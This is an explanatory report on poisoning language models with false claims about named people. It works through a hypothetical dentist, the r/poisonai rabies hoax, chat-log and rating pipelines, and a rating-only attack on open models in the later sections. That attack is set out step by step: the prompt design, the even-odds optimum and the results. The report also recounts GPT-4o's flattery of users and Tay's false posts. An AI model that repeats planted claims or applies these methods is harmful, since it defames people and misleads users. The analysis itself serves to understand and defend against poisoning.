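# Planting False Claims About Specific People Through Language Model Training Data

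## What it means to plant a false claim in a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up other people, such as a job applicant, a landlord or a new dentist. Companies train the models largely on text that outsiders wrote. Most of it comes from the web, and in many products some comes from users' conversations and ratings, so a hostile outsider has a chance to add misleading material. A *planted claim* is a false statement about a particular person that someone deliberately tries to make a model repeat. *Data poisoning* is the wider term for adding or altering training data to change what a model does.

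Suppose a dentist named Mara Ellvig works in a mid-sized town. The web holds little about her beyond her practice's page, a few directory listings and some patient reviews. She has never been convicted of a crime. Somebody with a grudge wants chatbots to tell anyone who asks that a court convicted her of fraud. This person has no access to an AI company's computers, but can publish web pages, chat with the product and rate its answers. Can any of these actions change what the model tells other people who ask about her?

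### Where the claim could get in

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the finished model. Training usually starts with pretraining, followed by post-training. Anthropic, for example, describes pretraining Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and varied datasets, then using "substantial post-training" to make it a useful assistant. Each stage uses different text, so the Ellvig claim could enter the model at either one.

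*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, and most of its text comes from the web. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a web page in the training set contains the sentence "A court convicted Mara Ellvig of fraud", and the model at first gives "fraud" a probability of 0.001. The penalty is about 6.9. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so a false sentence changes the parameters exactly as a true one would.

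*Continued pretraining* resumes the same procedure on an existing model, with newer or more specialised text. A firm might do this to teach a model recent court news, and could collect a fake report about Ellvig along with the real ones. The training set is usually much smaller than the original, so a single page makes up a larger share of it.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Paid writers and other models produce some of the examples, and companies may take others from real conversations. The claim enters the training data if one of these answers contains it.

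*Preference tuning* makes approved answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Two common methods are KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which uses single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which uses pairs of answers where a rater preferred one. Because a rating adds no text, Ellvig's enemy would first need the model to write the false sentence in an answer and could then approve it. Experimenters have planted made-up facts through ratings alone.

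A single commercial model can have nearly all of these openings. According to InfoQ (2025), Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on public web text, third-party data, work by labelling services and contractors, material from users who had opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic also deduplicated and filtered the data, which may remove a planted claim.

*Retrieval* changes a model's answer without any training, so the parameters stay the same. When a user asks about Ellvig, the product searches the web, puts text from a few pages into the prompt and has the model answer from it. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which only 13 words of retrieved text from a user-written site, such as Reddit or Wikipedia, could change an AI agent's output fairly consistently.

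### Four causes of the same false sentence

Suppose a chatbot does tell a patient that a court convicted Ellvig of fraud. That alone doesn't show that anyone poisoned its training data.

The model may have made up the conviction. A model gives some probability to every possible continuation, so it can produce a fluent guess about a court case even for a person it has learned almost nothing about. This is usually called *hallucination*, and it can happen without any text about Ellvig. The model may also have confused two people with similar names, in which case the source would be an accurate report about a different woman, Maria Ellving, who went to prison. A third possibility is that the model retrieved a false page seconds before it answered. The fourth is training on false data, the only case in which the model learned the claim from text about Ellvig herself.

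The third and fourth causes both involve a falsehood somebody wrote about Ellvig, and asking again in a fresh chat with web search off separates them. A claim that came from a page found by search goes away, because the page is no longer in the prompt. If the model learned the claim in training, the claim is in its parameters and persists even if the page has since vanished from the web.

Hallucination and confusion take more care to distinguish from a planted claim, since both can happen with search off. An invented conviction tends to change between attempts, such as from fraud to malpractice, because no training text states it, but models do sometimes repeat the same invention. A mix-up can be more consistent, but its details will match someone else's real record. A planted claim that the model learned should reappear with the attacker's details, such as the court and the year. The distinction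 matters for correcting the model, and it may matter in lawsuits over such answers.

### The rabies answer

A well-known case from June 2026 shows how easily people can mistake retrieved claims for ones a model learned in training. DuckDuckGo users could read in an AI-written answer above their search results that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vice President JD Vance had died of it before him, although both men were alive.

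The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group that started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June. Its members post absurd falsehoods, hoping that AI systems will pick them up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls the group "r/poison", but the Reddit spokesperson it quotes and the other reports call it r/poisonai. In the members' version, Vance bit Trump after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised that the bite would bring superpowers. One post gave Vance's age as 205. Reddit took no action against the group, saying it was clearly satire.

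*Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes Reddit posts with mock obituaries and forged screenshots, and commenters who played along as if the deaths were real. WKNA49, a site posing as a local news outlet, then ran the story as news. The site appears to be largely AI-run, according to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026). DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature then repeated the story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. It did not cite Reddit, so the story probably reached Search Assist through WKNA49.

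Several accounts describe this as a model that had learned a lie. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed and regurgitated" the posts. An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), blames "poisoned training or input data", which leaves open whether the claim came from training or input data. Accounts of other cases blur the same distinction. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a journalist's stunt that got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to praise the journalist's hot-dog eating, although at least the search tools answer from web searches.

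The design of Search Assist already points to retrieval. DuckDuckGo says the feature scans the web for relevant content, writes a short answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. Its chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, adds in *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google’s AI Overviews* that the feature has its own web crawler and usually keeps to two sources, partly because models can get confused by a lot of overlapping information. The drawback of using two sources is that one false page makes up half the evidence.

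The citations fit this account, although cited pages don't always support the claims attached to them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a Washington University in St. Louis study that found the cited pages failed to support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Here, however, the WKNA49 article told the same story as the answer. The ABC News report is stronger evidence, because it was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and did not mention Trump. A web search for rabies deaths would find that report, but a model repeating something it had learned about Trump would be unlikely to cite it.

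The five outside models that DuckDuckGo's AI products use were trained too early for their original training data to include r/poisonai, let alone a death dated 7 June 2026. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, lists the five but does not identify the one that wrote the answer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, while InfoQ gives February 2025 for the web text. The dates may differ because they were counted in different ways, since Anthropic's *Choosing a model* separates the full date range of the training data from an earlier date up to which a model's knowledge is most reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 nano* and *GPT-5.4 mini* both give a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025. The remaining two models, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b, came out in January and August 2025.

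DuckDuckGo could have trained one of the open models further on recent pages, or used a model that is not on the list, but nothing suggests that it did. Ratings are also an unlikely route. Weinberg calls the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on Search Assist a primary signal for improvement, but DuckDuckGo also says its AI features involve no training on users' data, and ratings would not explain the cited pages.

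Two further facts support the same conclusion. Antipov reports that the AI search of another company, Brave, also repeated the story of Vance's death, and the simplest explanation is that both products drew on the same web pages. DuckDuckGo, which said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", had also fixed the answer by 27 June, two days after the first press reports. This quick fix is the weakest evidence of all, because a company can also block a single answer that its model learned in training.

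The rabies answer was not typical of AI search either. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, much like the query "when did trump die of rabies" in a screenshot of the DuckDuckGo answer. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries in search engines did worse but still debunked a majority overall. Google's did better than DuckDuckGo's, while Bing's did worse and mostly failed. NPR also reports a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, who found more errors where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. An American president is covered by the whole press, but Ellvig has only a practice page and some reviews,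 and no newspaper would have reason to report that she was *not* convicted.

A page that misleads a search product today can end up in a training set later. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* warns of this step because "citations and sources vanish" in training data, so a reader can no longer check where a statement came from. But companies discard much of what they collect before they train on it, so the step is not as automatic as the column suggests.

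### Backdoors, and who the attacker is

Much of the research on data poisoning concerns *backdoors*, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger string. A model with a backdoor might describe Ellvig correctly unless the user's question contains a certain run of nonsense characters. That is useless to her enemy, because no patient would type those characters. The planted claim has to appear for any user who asks about her, however they word the question.

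This makes a planted claim harder to achieve than a backdoor in one respect. An attacker planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that hardly any other text contains, so little else in the training data counteracts the attack. But Ellvig's name already appears in text that connects her with root canals and opening hours, and the model has to repeat the fraud claim in answer to ordinary questions despite that text. A planted claim is also easier to discover, since anyone can ask the model about her. Results about backdoors therefore don't automatically apply to claims about people.

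The attacker's position determines which openings they can use. One person can hold more than one of these positions, and an organised group can hold several at scale.

| Position | What the attacker controls | Where it can enter |
|---|---|---|
| User who rates | Thumbs up or down on answers the model wrote | Preference tuning |
| User who writes | The text of conversations, if the company trains on them | Mainly SFT and preference tuning |
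| Web poster | Pages, forum posts, comments | Pretraining, continued pretraining, retrieval |
| Insider | The training data itself, as an employee or contractor | Any stage |

The members of r/poisonai were web posters. Ellvig's enemy could take any of the first three positions without anyone's permission. This report doesn't consider insiders from here on, because a person who can edit the training set directly doesn't need to get past a crawler or manipulate a rating system, and the defence against them depends mostly on staff access controls and internal security.

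## How conversations and ratings become training data

Ellvig's enemy can type the false claim that Ellvig was convicted into a chatbot in a minute. For the claim to reach anyone else through training, the company has to keep the conversation, select it, and train the model on those particular words. Companies publish a fair amount about what they keep, but much less about which chats they select and what they do with them, so the best guide to those steps is how the training methods work.

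### What the companies may use

The broadest comparison of company terms is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence on Amazon is thin. Its written policies don't mention AI training, so the finding rests on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Companies generally don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer agrees.

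Anthropic joined the other five only that autumn, having previously trained on consumer chats only when users opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms and decide whether to allow training on their chats. Anthropic presents this as a choice each user makes, while King and colleagues class it as an opt-out.

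Other terms have changed since the study. In an older copy of the privacy FAQ for its Copilot chatbot, Microsoft promised not to train on uploaded files, whatever the user's settings. It now lists uploaded images and files among its training data, though it removes identifying details first. A forged court document could therefore enter the training data alongside typed text. OpenAI has added an exception to its opt-out. In *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it reserves the right to use sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive work, even when they have switched training off.

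King and colleagues wrote that Google offered no clear way to opt out of training, but they listed one in their comparison table. Google's position is now clearer, as its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, with a Q&A updated in August 2026, describes a setting called Keep Activity. Turning it off keeps future chats out of model training unless the user sends feedback, but Google can still process chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

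The Stanford study left out xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* of October 2026, people who log in can choose whether the company trains on their chats, while people who use Grok without logging in grant the company full training rights where the law permits. These terms don't cover Grok inside the social network X, which has its own terms.

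Meta offered the least control of the companies in the study. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out, and found that Meta also uses posts, photos and captions from its other products, though not private messages. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* describes a later update under which Meta uses people's interactions with its AI tools to personalise ads and content, with no opt-out in the United States. This personalisation affects what Meta shows the same user, so it isn't evidence of more training.

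Opting out of training often does not cover conversations that a user rates. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may submit the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation, for up to five years, and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. With Google's Keep Activity setting off, sending feedback gives the company the last 24 hours of the user's chats. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) said the company might train on feedback after an opt-out but did not say whether that included the surrounding conversation.

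| Company | Consumer chats by default | Opt-out | How long the company keeps chats | Business accounts | Feedback after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used | Yes | Indefinitely, according to King and colleagues; temporary chats up to 30 days | Not used by default | Whole conversation may be used |
| Anthropic | Used, according to King and colleagues | Yes | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Not used by default | Whole conversation may be used |
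| Google | Used | Yes | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat | Separate terms may apply | Last 24 hours of chats may be used |
| Meta, according to King and colleagues | Used | No clear route | Indefinitely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Used if signed in, except in some countries | Yes | 18 months by default | Not used | Unclear |
| SpaceXSI | Apparently used | Yes, if logged in | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | Not used, according to xAI in 2025 | Feedback may be used, according to xAI in 2025 |

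Business accounts have similar exceptions. When a user of Anthropic's commercial products gives a rating, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for training*. An organisation on OpenAI's developer platform can switch on a thumbs-down button that lets its members share the conversation up to that point. In its workplace Copilot, Microsoft collects only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down until the user presses Submit.

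Only the person typing can use these controls. Ellvig has no setting that keeps other people's conversations about her out of training, and her enemy has no reason to opt out. Strict privacy settings for users therefore give her little protection. They may even make an attacker's chats a slightly larger share of the training data, because careful users have withdrawn theirs.

When a person opts out of model training, Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but the data remains in runs that have already started and in finished models, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*. If Ellvig's enemy had second thoughts, opting out would not remove the claim from a model that had already learned it.

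Still, the terms mostly state what a company *may* do with chats, and a product with hundreds of millions of users produces far more conversation than anyone needs for fine-tuning. Outsiders don't know what fraction is selected for training. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on disclosure, gave xAI a score of zero for disclosing the main sources of its own usage data used in training. Companies also filter chats before training, and some remove names, which would leave a claim about an unnamed dentist.

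### Which words a model learns from

Suppose the conversation does reach supervised fine-tuning. The procedure divides it into the turns so far and the reply that came next. The model reads everything, but the training penalty usually counts only the assistant's tokens:

L = −Σ ln *p*(token | everything before it), summed over the assistant's replies

Engineers call this masking, because it hides the user's tokens from the penalty. It makes sense for a company that wants a model to answer questions rather than imitate the people asking them, but a developer can turn it off.

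An enemy of Ellvig, a dentist, might falsely tell an assistant that a court convicted her of fraud, then ask whether to change dentists. If the assistant gives general advice on choosing a dentist, the false claim adds nothing to the training loss. Training makes the model more likely to give that advice in response to that message, and may also slightly teach it to accept accusations without question. If the assistant had instead replied that it knew of no conviction, training would have made the model more likely to express that doubt.

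If the assistant repeats the claim, the false words become training targets. For example, Ellvig's enemy might ask for help with a complaint, and the assistant's draft might refer to "Ellvig's fraud conviction". This helps an attacker less than it seems to, because the model can predict "fraud" by copying it from the user's message a few lines above.

Training pushes up the model's score for a target token by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. In an invented example, a model that has never seen the claim might give "fraud" a probability of 0.001, so the push is 0.999. If the accusation is already in the conversation, the probability might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05, about a twentieth as large. Training then mostly reinforces reusing details that a user has supplied, which is useful for drafting letters but won't make the model produce the claim when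 a patient asks about Ellvig in a new chat.

Continued pretraining removes this protection. If a company trains on every word of its logs as ordinary text, the model learns to predict the user's sentences, as it would those on a web page. Repeating a sentence in the same chat has much less effect than its first appearance, because the model can predict the repetition by copying. Companies' published terms seldom specify the training stage. A phrase such as "train our models" covers both continued pretraining and fine-tuning, so a reader can't tell whether the company masks users' words.

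Rewriting can have a similar effect, because it can remove the claim from the conversation it could be copied from. Companies can have a model turn logs into cleaner training examples, such as short questions with self-contained answers. If that model treated what Ellvig's enemy wrote as true, it could produce a question about who she is and an answer that mentions the conviction. Fine-tuning a model on this pair would make it more likely to state the claim without a hint from the user, which is what her enemy wants. The rewriting model could also drop the accusation as unsupported, or drop her name, so the result depends heavily on its instructions.

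People also rewrite answers. Google's reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who recognised an unsupported allegation could replace it with a cautious reply, and training on that reply would make the model less likely to repeat the claim. But a reviewer reading a well-written complaint letter about a dentist in another country may have no reason to check whether the dentist has a criminal record.

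A user's false statement in a chat has a fairly weak effect on what a model learns in ordinary fine-tuning. The more serious risks depend on how a company processes its chat logs, which companies disclose little about.

### What a rating changes

Ratings let users influence which answers the model learns to prefer. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* says the company's models can learn from "an aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections". A company can train on ratings in two main ways, which treat a rating about Ellvig quite differently.

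In direct preference tuning, the rated answer is a training example, so a thumbs-up on an answer containing the false conviction trains the model to favor those words. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted made-up facts this way in *LLM Hypnosis*.

The other way uses a *reward model*, a separate model that learns to predict how people will rate an answer. It gives each answer a score *r*. If the ratings are thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a developer can train it so that 1/(1 + e^−*r*) matches the chance of a thumbs-up, so a score of 0 means an even chance and a score of 2 means about 88 per cent. The chatbot then writes new answers to a set of practice prompts, and training makes its high-scoring answers more likely.

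Training through a reward model makes a rating's effect on the claim less direct. A few thumbs-ups might teach the reward model to score the accusation against Ellvig slightly higher. This changes the chatbot only if a practice prompt leads it to write about her and it at least occasionally produces the accusation, so that the reward model can score it. Few sets of practice prompts are likely to mention her, a dentist in a mid-sized town. A reward model more readily learns patterns that appear across thousands of ratings, such as a preference for longer or friendlier answers.

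On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes, including work on memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

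OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery, so it gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

People rating answers for ordinary reasons helped change how a model with hundreds of millions of users behaved, without any attack. But the change was in the model's manner and came from a vast number of ratings that roughly agreed, so it doesn't show that a handful of ratings could teach ChatGPT a fact about one person. The likelier danger for Ellvig is indirect. A model that has learned to please users is more likely to agree when someone asks a question that assumes she was convicted, and its agreement then enters the logs in the assistant's own words.

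### When training follows within hours

Chatbot companies usually gather data over weeks or months before they release a new model, but some products are updated much faster. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Cursor trains Tab on whether users accept or ignore each suggestion. In September 2025, the company reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took an hour and a half to two hours.

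The reward was 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing none. If a user accepts with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

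A system like this could learn something harmful and spread it to users before anyone had looked at the data, so its speed is a security problem. But it would be of little use to someone with a grudge against Ellvig, because the feedback comes from programmers deciding whether to accept a line of code, and almost no code mentions a dentist. A chatbot that updates from conversations would suit her enemy better. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) calls this *dialog-based learning* and considers attackers who pose as ordinary users, but it focuses on toxic language and doesn't test false claims about people.

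Microsoft's Tay is the usual example of a chatbot that users corrupted. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and promoted it as a bot that got smarter the more people chatted with it. Users bombarded it with racist and sexist messages, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research organisation, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not identify.

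Much of what people remember as the chatbot Tay learning was only repetition. Users found that Tay would post whatever they told it to repeat, and reporters traced many of the worst posts to this feature. Repeating a sentence this way doesn't change the model, so the sentence won't necessarily appear again when the next person asks a question.

Other posts are harder to explain. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The claim was false, and the user had not dictated it. It could have come from other users' messages, from the public data that Microsoft had used to build Tay, or from a clumsy combination of both. Microsoft's apology doesn't make clear which. The incident supports the conclusion that a public bot with weak safeguards can go wrong quickly, but it is poor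 evidence that users taught a model lasting facts.

### Chats that leave the company

Developers can also train a model on conversations people had with another developer's chatbot. In March 2023, university researchers released Vicuna, an open chatbot they built by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT exchanges. Researchers have since published larger collections, such as WildChat (2024), which contains a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT.

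Anyone can download such a collection, and each developer decides how to use it. In fine-tuning with masking, a false claim about Ellvig again has little influence unless the assistant repeated it. If a developer adds the collection to pretraining text, the model trains on every word, including the user's. If the company that ran the original chat deletes its copy, other people's copies remain, so a published log may outlast the account that created it.

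Sharing a single chat can have a similar effect. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index shared conversations, then dropped the feature after a public backlash. They found that Amazon also posts shared Nova chats for indexing, with the user's name removed. xAI warned users that search engines might index a Grok conversation if they posted its link publicly.

Removing the user's name from a chat does not protect a third person whom the user discusses. A company's promise not to train on a chat also does not bind outside crawlers that find it on the web. If another developer collects the public page and keeps it in its training data, the resulting model may learn from a malicious user's messages as readily as from the assistant's replies.

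### Documented cases

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report a real case of poisoning through public data. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. The researcher worked alone and had no access to DeepSeek's computers.

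None of these is a documented case of a claim about a named person passing through chat logs into a deployed model. The DeepSeek case concerned safety restrictions, and its source was code on the open web. Users' ratings influenced the GPT-4o update, but the effect was on the model's tone. Tay said false things about people, but no one has established that it learned them from users.

Such a case would be hard to prove from outside, because only the person who wrote a private chat and the company that stored it can see it, whereas anyone can find text in a public repository or posts like those on r/poisonai. If a chatbot told Ellvig's patients about a conviction it had learned of from such a chat, they would find no page containing the story, and most would reasonably suppose that the model had made it up.

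## Planting a claim through ratings alone

A rating adds no text, so an attacker who can submit only prompts and ratings must first get the model to write the false claim. In July 2025, Hilel and colleagues described a way to do this and used it to change which statements a small open model picked as true. They presented a revised version of the paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. It adds tests in which the model answers in its own words, and the attack was much less successful in those tests.

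### Getting the model to write the sentence

If Ellvig's enemy asks a chatbot who she is, the model is very unlikely to write that a court convicted her of fraud, so the enemy has no false answer to reward. The attacker in the paper instead puts one true and one false statement in the prompt and asks the model to choose one at random. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up if the model chooses the false statement and a thumbs-down if it chooses the true one. In a second variant, the prompt also contains the question the attacker expects other people to ask.

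Hilel and colleagues give two reasons for this design. The rated prompt should resemble the eventual question so that the effect of training carries over to that question. The false answer should be fairly likely but not certain, so that it turns up often and training can still make it more likely.

Models largely comply with the request. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the false statement 46.67 per cent of the time, averaged over three trials of 300 answers. Zephyr-7B-beta, another open model of that size, gave it 68 per cent of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. GPT-5 gave it 43 per cent of the time in five trials of 30 answers.

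The GPT-5 test shows only that a commercial model would follow such an instruction. The team contacted major AI companies about the weakness but did not train GPT-5 or any other production system on the resulting ratings. None of its experiments targeted a named person. A chatbot might refuse to write that a real dentist is a convicted fraudster, even as one of two options, in which case her enemy would again have no false claim to approve.

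### What the two training methods do with a rating

Most of the experiments used KTO, the method for single ratings that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). In the simple form used here, each rated answer contributes this loss, and training tries to make the average as small as possible:

L = 1 − σ(*f* β (*r* − *z*₀)), where *r* = ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

- *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer.
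- *f* is the rating, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer after that prompt.
- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. Here the copy is the model as it was before this training.
- *r* is the log-ratio reward. It is zero if the answer is as likely as it was at the start, and positive if it has become more likely.
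- *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the answers that the model in training would now write, so it measures how far the model has drifted in general.
- σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how quickly the loss levels off as an answer moves away from its starting probability. Hilel and colleagues set it to 0.1.

After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as *r* rises, so training makes the answer more likely. A thumbs-down has the opposite effect. Training holds *z*₀ fixed at each step and, in practice, estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts.

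The original formula also multiplies the loss on approved answers by a weight, λ_D, and the loss on disapproved answers by another, λ_U. Both equal 1 by default. If a company has ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting approved answers 10 to 15 times as heavily as disapproved ones. An attacker's thumbs-up would then get the same extra weight as everybody else's.

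DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. The loss for one pair, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is:

L = −ln σ(β*r*₊ − β*r*₋)

*r*₊ is the log-ratio reward of the preferred answer and *r*₋ is that of the rejected answer. The other symbols mean the same as in KTO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so training can reduce the loss by making the preferred answer more likely or the rejected one less likely.

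### Why an even chance works best

Suppose the model chooses the false statement with probability *p* and the true one with probability 1 − *p*. Then *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*), where *s* is the score (or *logit*) of the false statement relative to the true one. Approving the false statement trains the model to raise ln *p*. The derivative of ln *p* with respect to *s* is 1 − *p*, the same gradient that a target token's logit gets in fine-tuning, so it is largest when the false statement is unlikely.

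But the attacker can approve the false statement only when it appears, which happens with probability *p*. The average push from one attempt is therefore proportional to:

*p* × (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 this comes to 0.25, its highest possible value. At *p* = 0.01 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, because the false statement appears only once in a hundred attempts. It is equally small at *p* = 0.99, because the statement already appears almost every time and training can raise its rate very little. The rates for Qwen, Zephyr and GPT-5 all give values between 0.21 and 0.25, so all three models were close to the best case for the attacker.

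A thumbs-down on the true statement helps the attacker just as much on average. The true statement appears with probability 1 − *p*, and making it less likely raises *s* by *p*, so the average increase is again *p*(1 − *p*). Rating both outcomes doubles the average increase, which still peaks at the same value of *p*.

This calculation counts attempts. If the number of ratings were the limit instead, each approval would have a larger effect on a rarer statement, since the push per approval is 0.99 at *p* = 0.01 and only 0.5 at *p* = 0.5. But the attacker would need about 100 attempts to get each approval at *p* = 0.01, compared with two at *p* = 0.5.

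Hilel and colleagues partly attribute the strong learning signal to a reward that starts near zero, where the KTO loss is steepest. That can't explain why even odds are better. The model and its frozen copy are identical when training starts, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is 0 for every answer, whether the model writes it half the time or once in a million. KTO therefore begins by multiplying every update by the same factor, β/4.

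The levelling-off of the loss also makes little difference later in training. If training raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.99, *r* would reach about 0.68. With β at 0.1 and drift ignored, the multiplier would fall only from 0.2500β to 0.2497β. The signal weakens because 1 − *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01 over the same range.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an answer's influence on KTO training fades as its reward becomes extremely high or low. They see this as a possible protection against mislabelled data, since KTO largely ignores an approved answer that the model has already become much less likely to give. But a newly planted claim starts with a reward of zero, where KTO gives it full weight.

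The same reasoning applies to DPO. If the model answers the attacker's prompt twice, the attacker can prefer the false answer only when exactly one of the two is false, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Half of the pairs are usable at *p* = 0.5, but only about 2 per cent are at *p* = 0.01.

### What the models learned to pick

The main experiments trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that Zephyr had already been trained on, so they should have taught it little. A script assembled the poisoned examples to imitate user logs, so no one entered those ratings by hand. The training adjusted a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters, and each run took less than an hour on one high-end chip.

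The team planted facts about an animal that doesn't exist, false financial news, and a habit of writing insecure code. It tested the models in two ways. A *forced-choice* test records whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true statement or a false one. In an *open-ended* test, the model answers a plain question in its own words.

| Planted content | Training examples (poisoned) | Test | Result |
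|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 2,000 (200) | Forced choice | 5% before; 51% after, or 65% with the question added |
| False financial news | 2,000 (200) | Forced choice | 34% before; 80.7% after |
| Insecure code | 2,000 (200) | Forced choice | 0–3% before; 53% after |
| Insecure code | 2,000 (200) | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented animal, false news | 1,000–5,000 (100–2,000) | Open-ended | No change |
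| False claims, with the question added | 10,000 (5,000) | Open-ended | 16% |
| Invented animal, using DPO | 2,000 (200) | Forced choice | Small rise |
| Invented animal, using DPO | 2,000 (200) | Open-ended | 5% |

The simpler attack raised the score from 5 to 51 per cent, about what a model would get by guessing between the two statements. It removed Zephyr's preference for the true statement without giving it much preference for the false one. Adding the expected question to the prompt raised the score to 65 per cent, which supports the idea that the effect carries over better between similar prompts. For comparison, Hilel and colleagues also ran a test in which they had full control of the data and put the false answer directly after a plain question, and the model chose the false statement 97 per cent of the time.

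The forced choice is an easy test for this attack because the rated prompts also show the model a true and a false statement. Training could have taught Zephyr to pick a particular sentence when it sees it, without teaching it anything it could recall unprompted. In the paper's printed examples, the false statement comes first in both the training prompts and the test questions. If the order never varied, some of the effect could come from a habit of picking the first statement. A general habit is unlikely, because the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 60 per cent.

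Because that score stays steady, a company that relies on general benchmarks to catch problems could miss this one. A model can become more likely to state a falsehood about one subject without getting any worse at history or physics.

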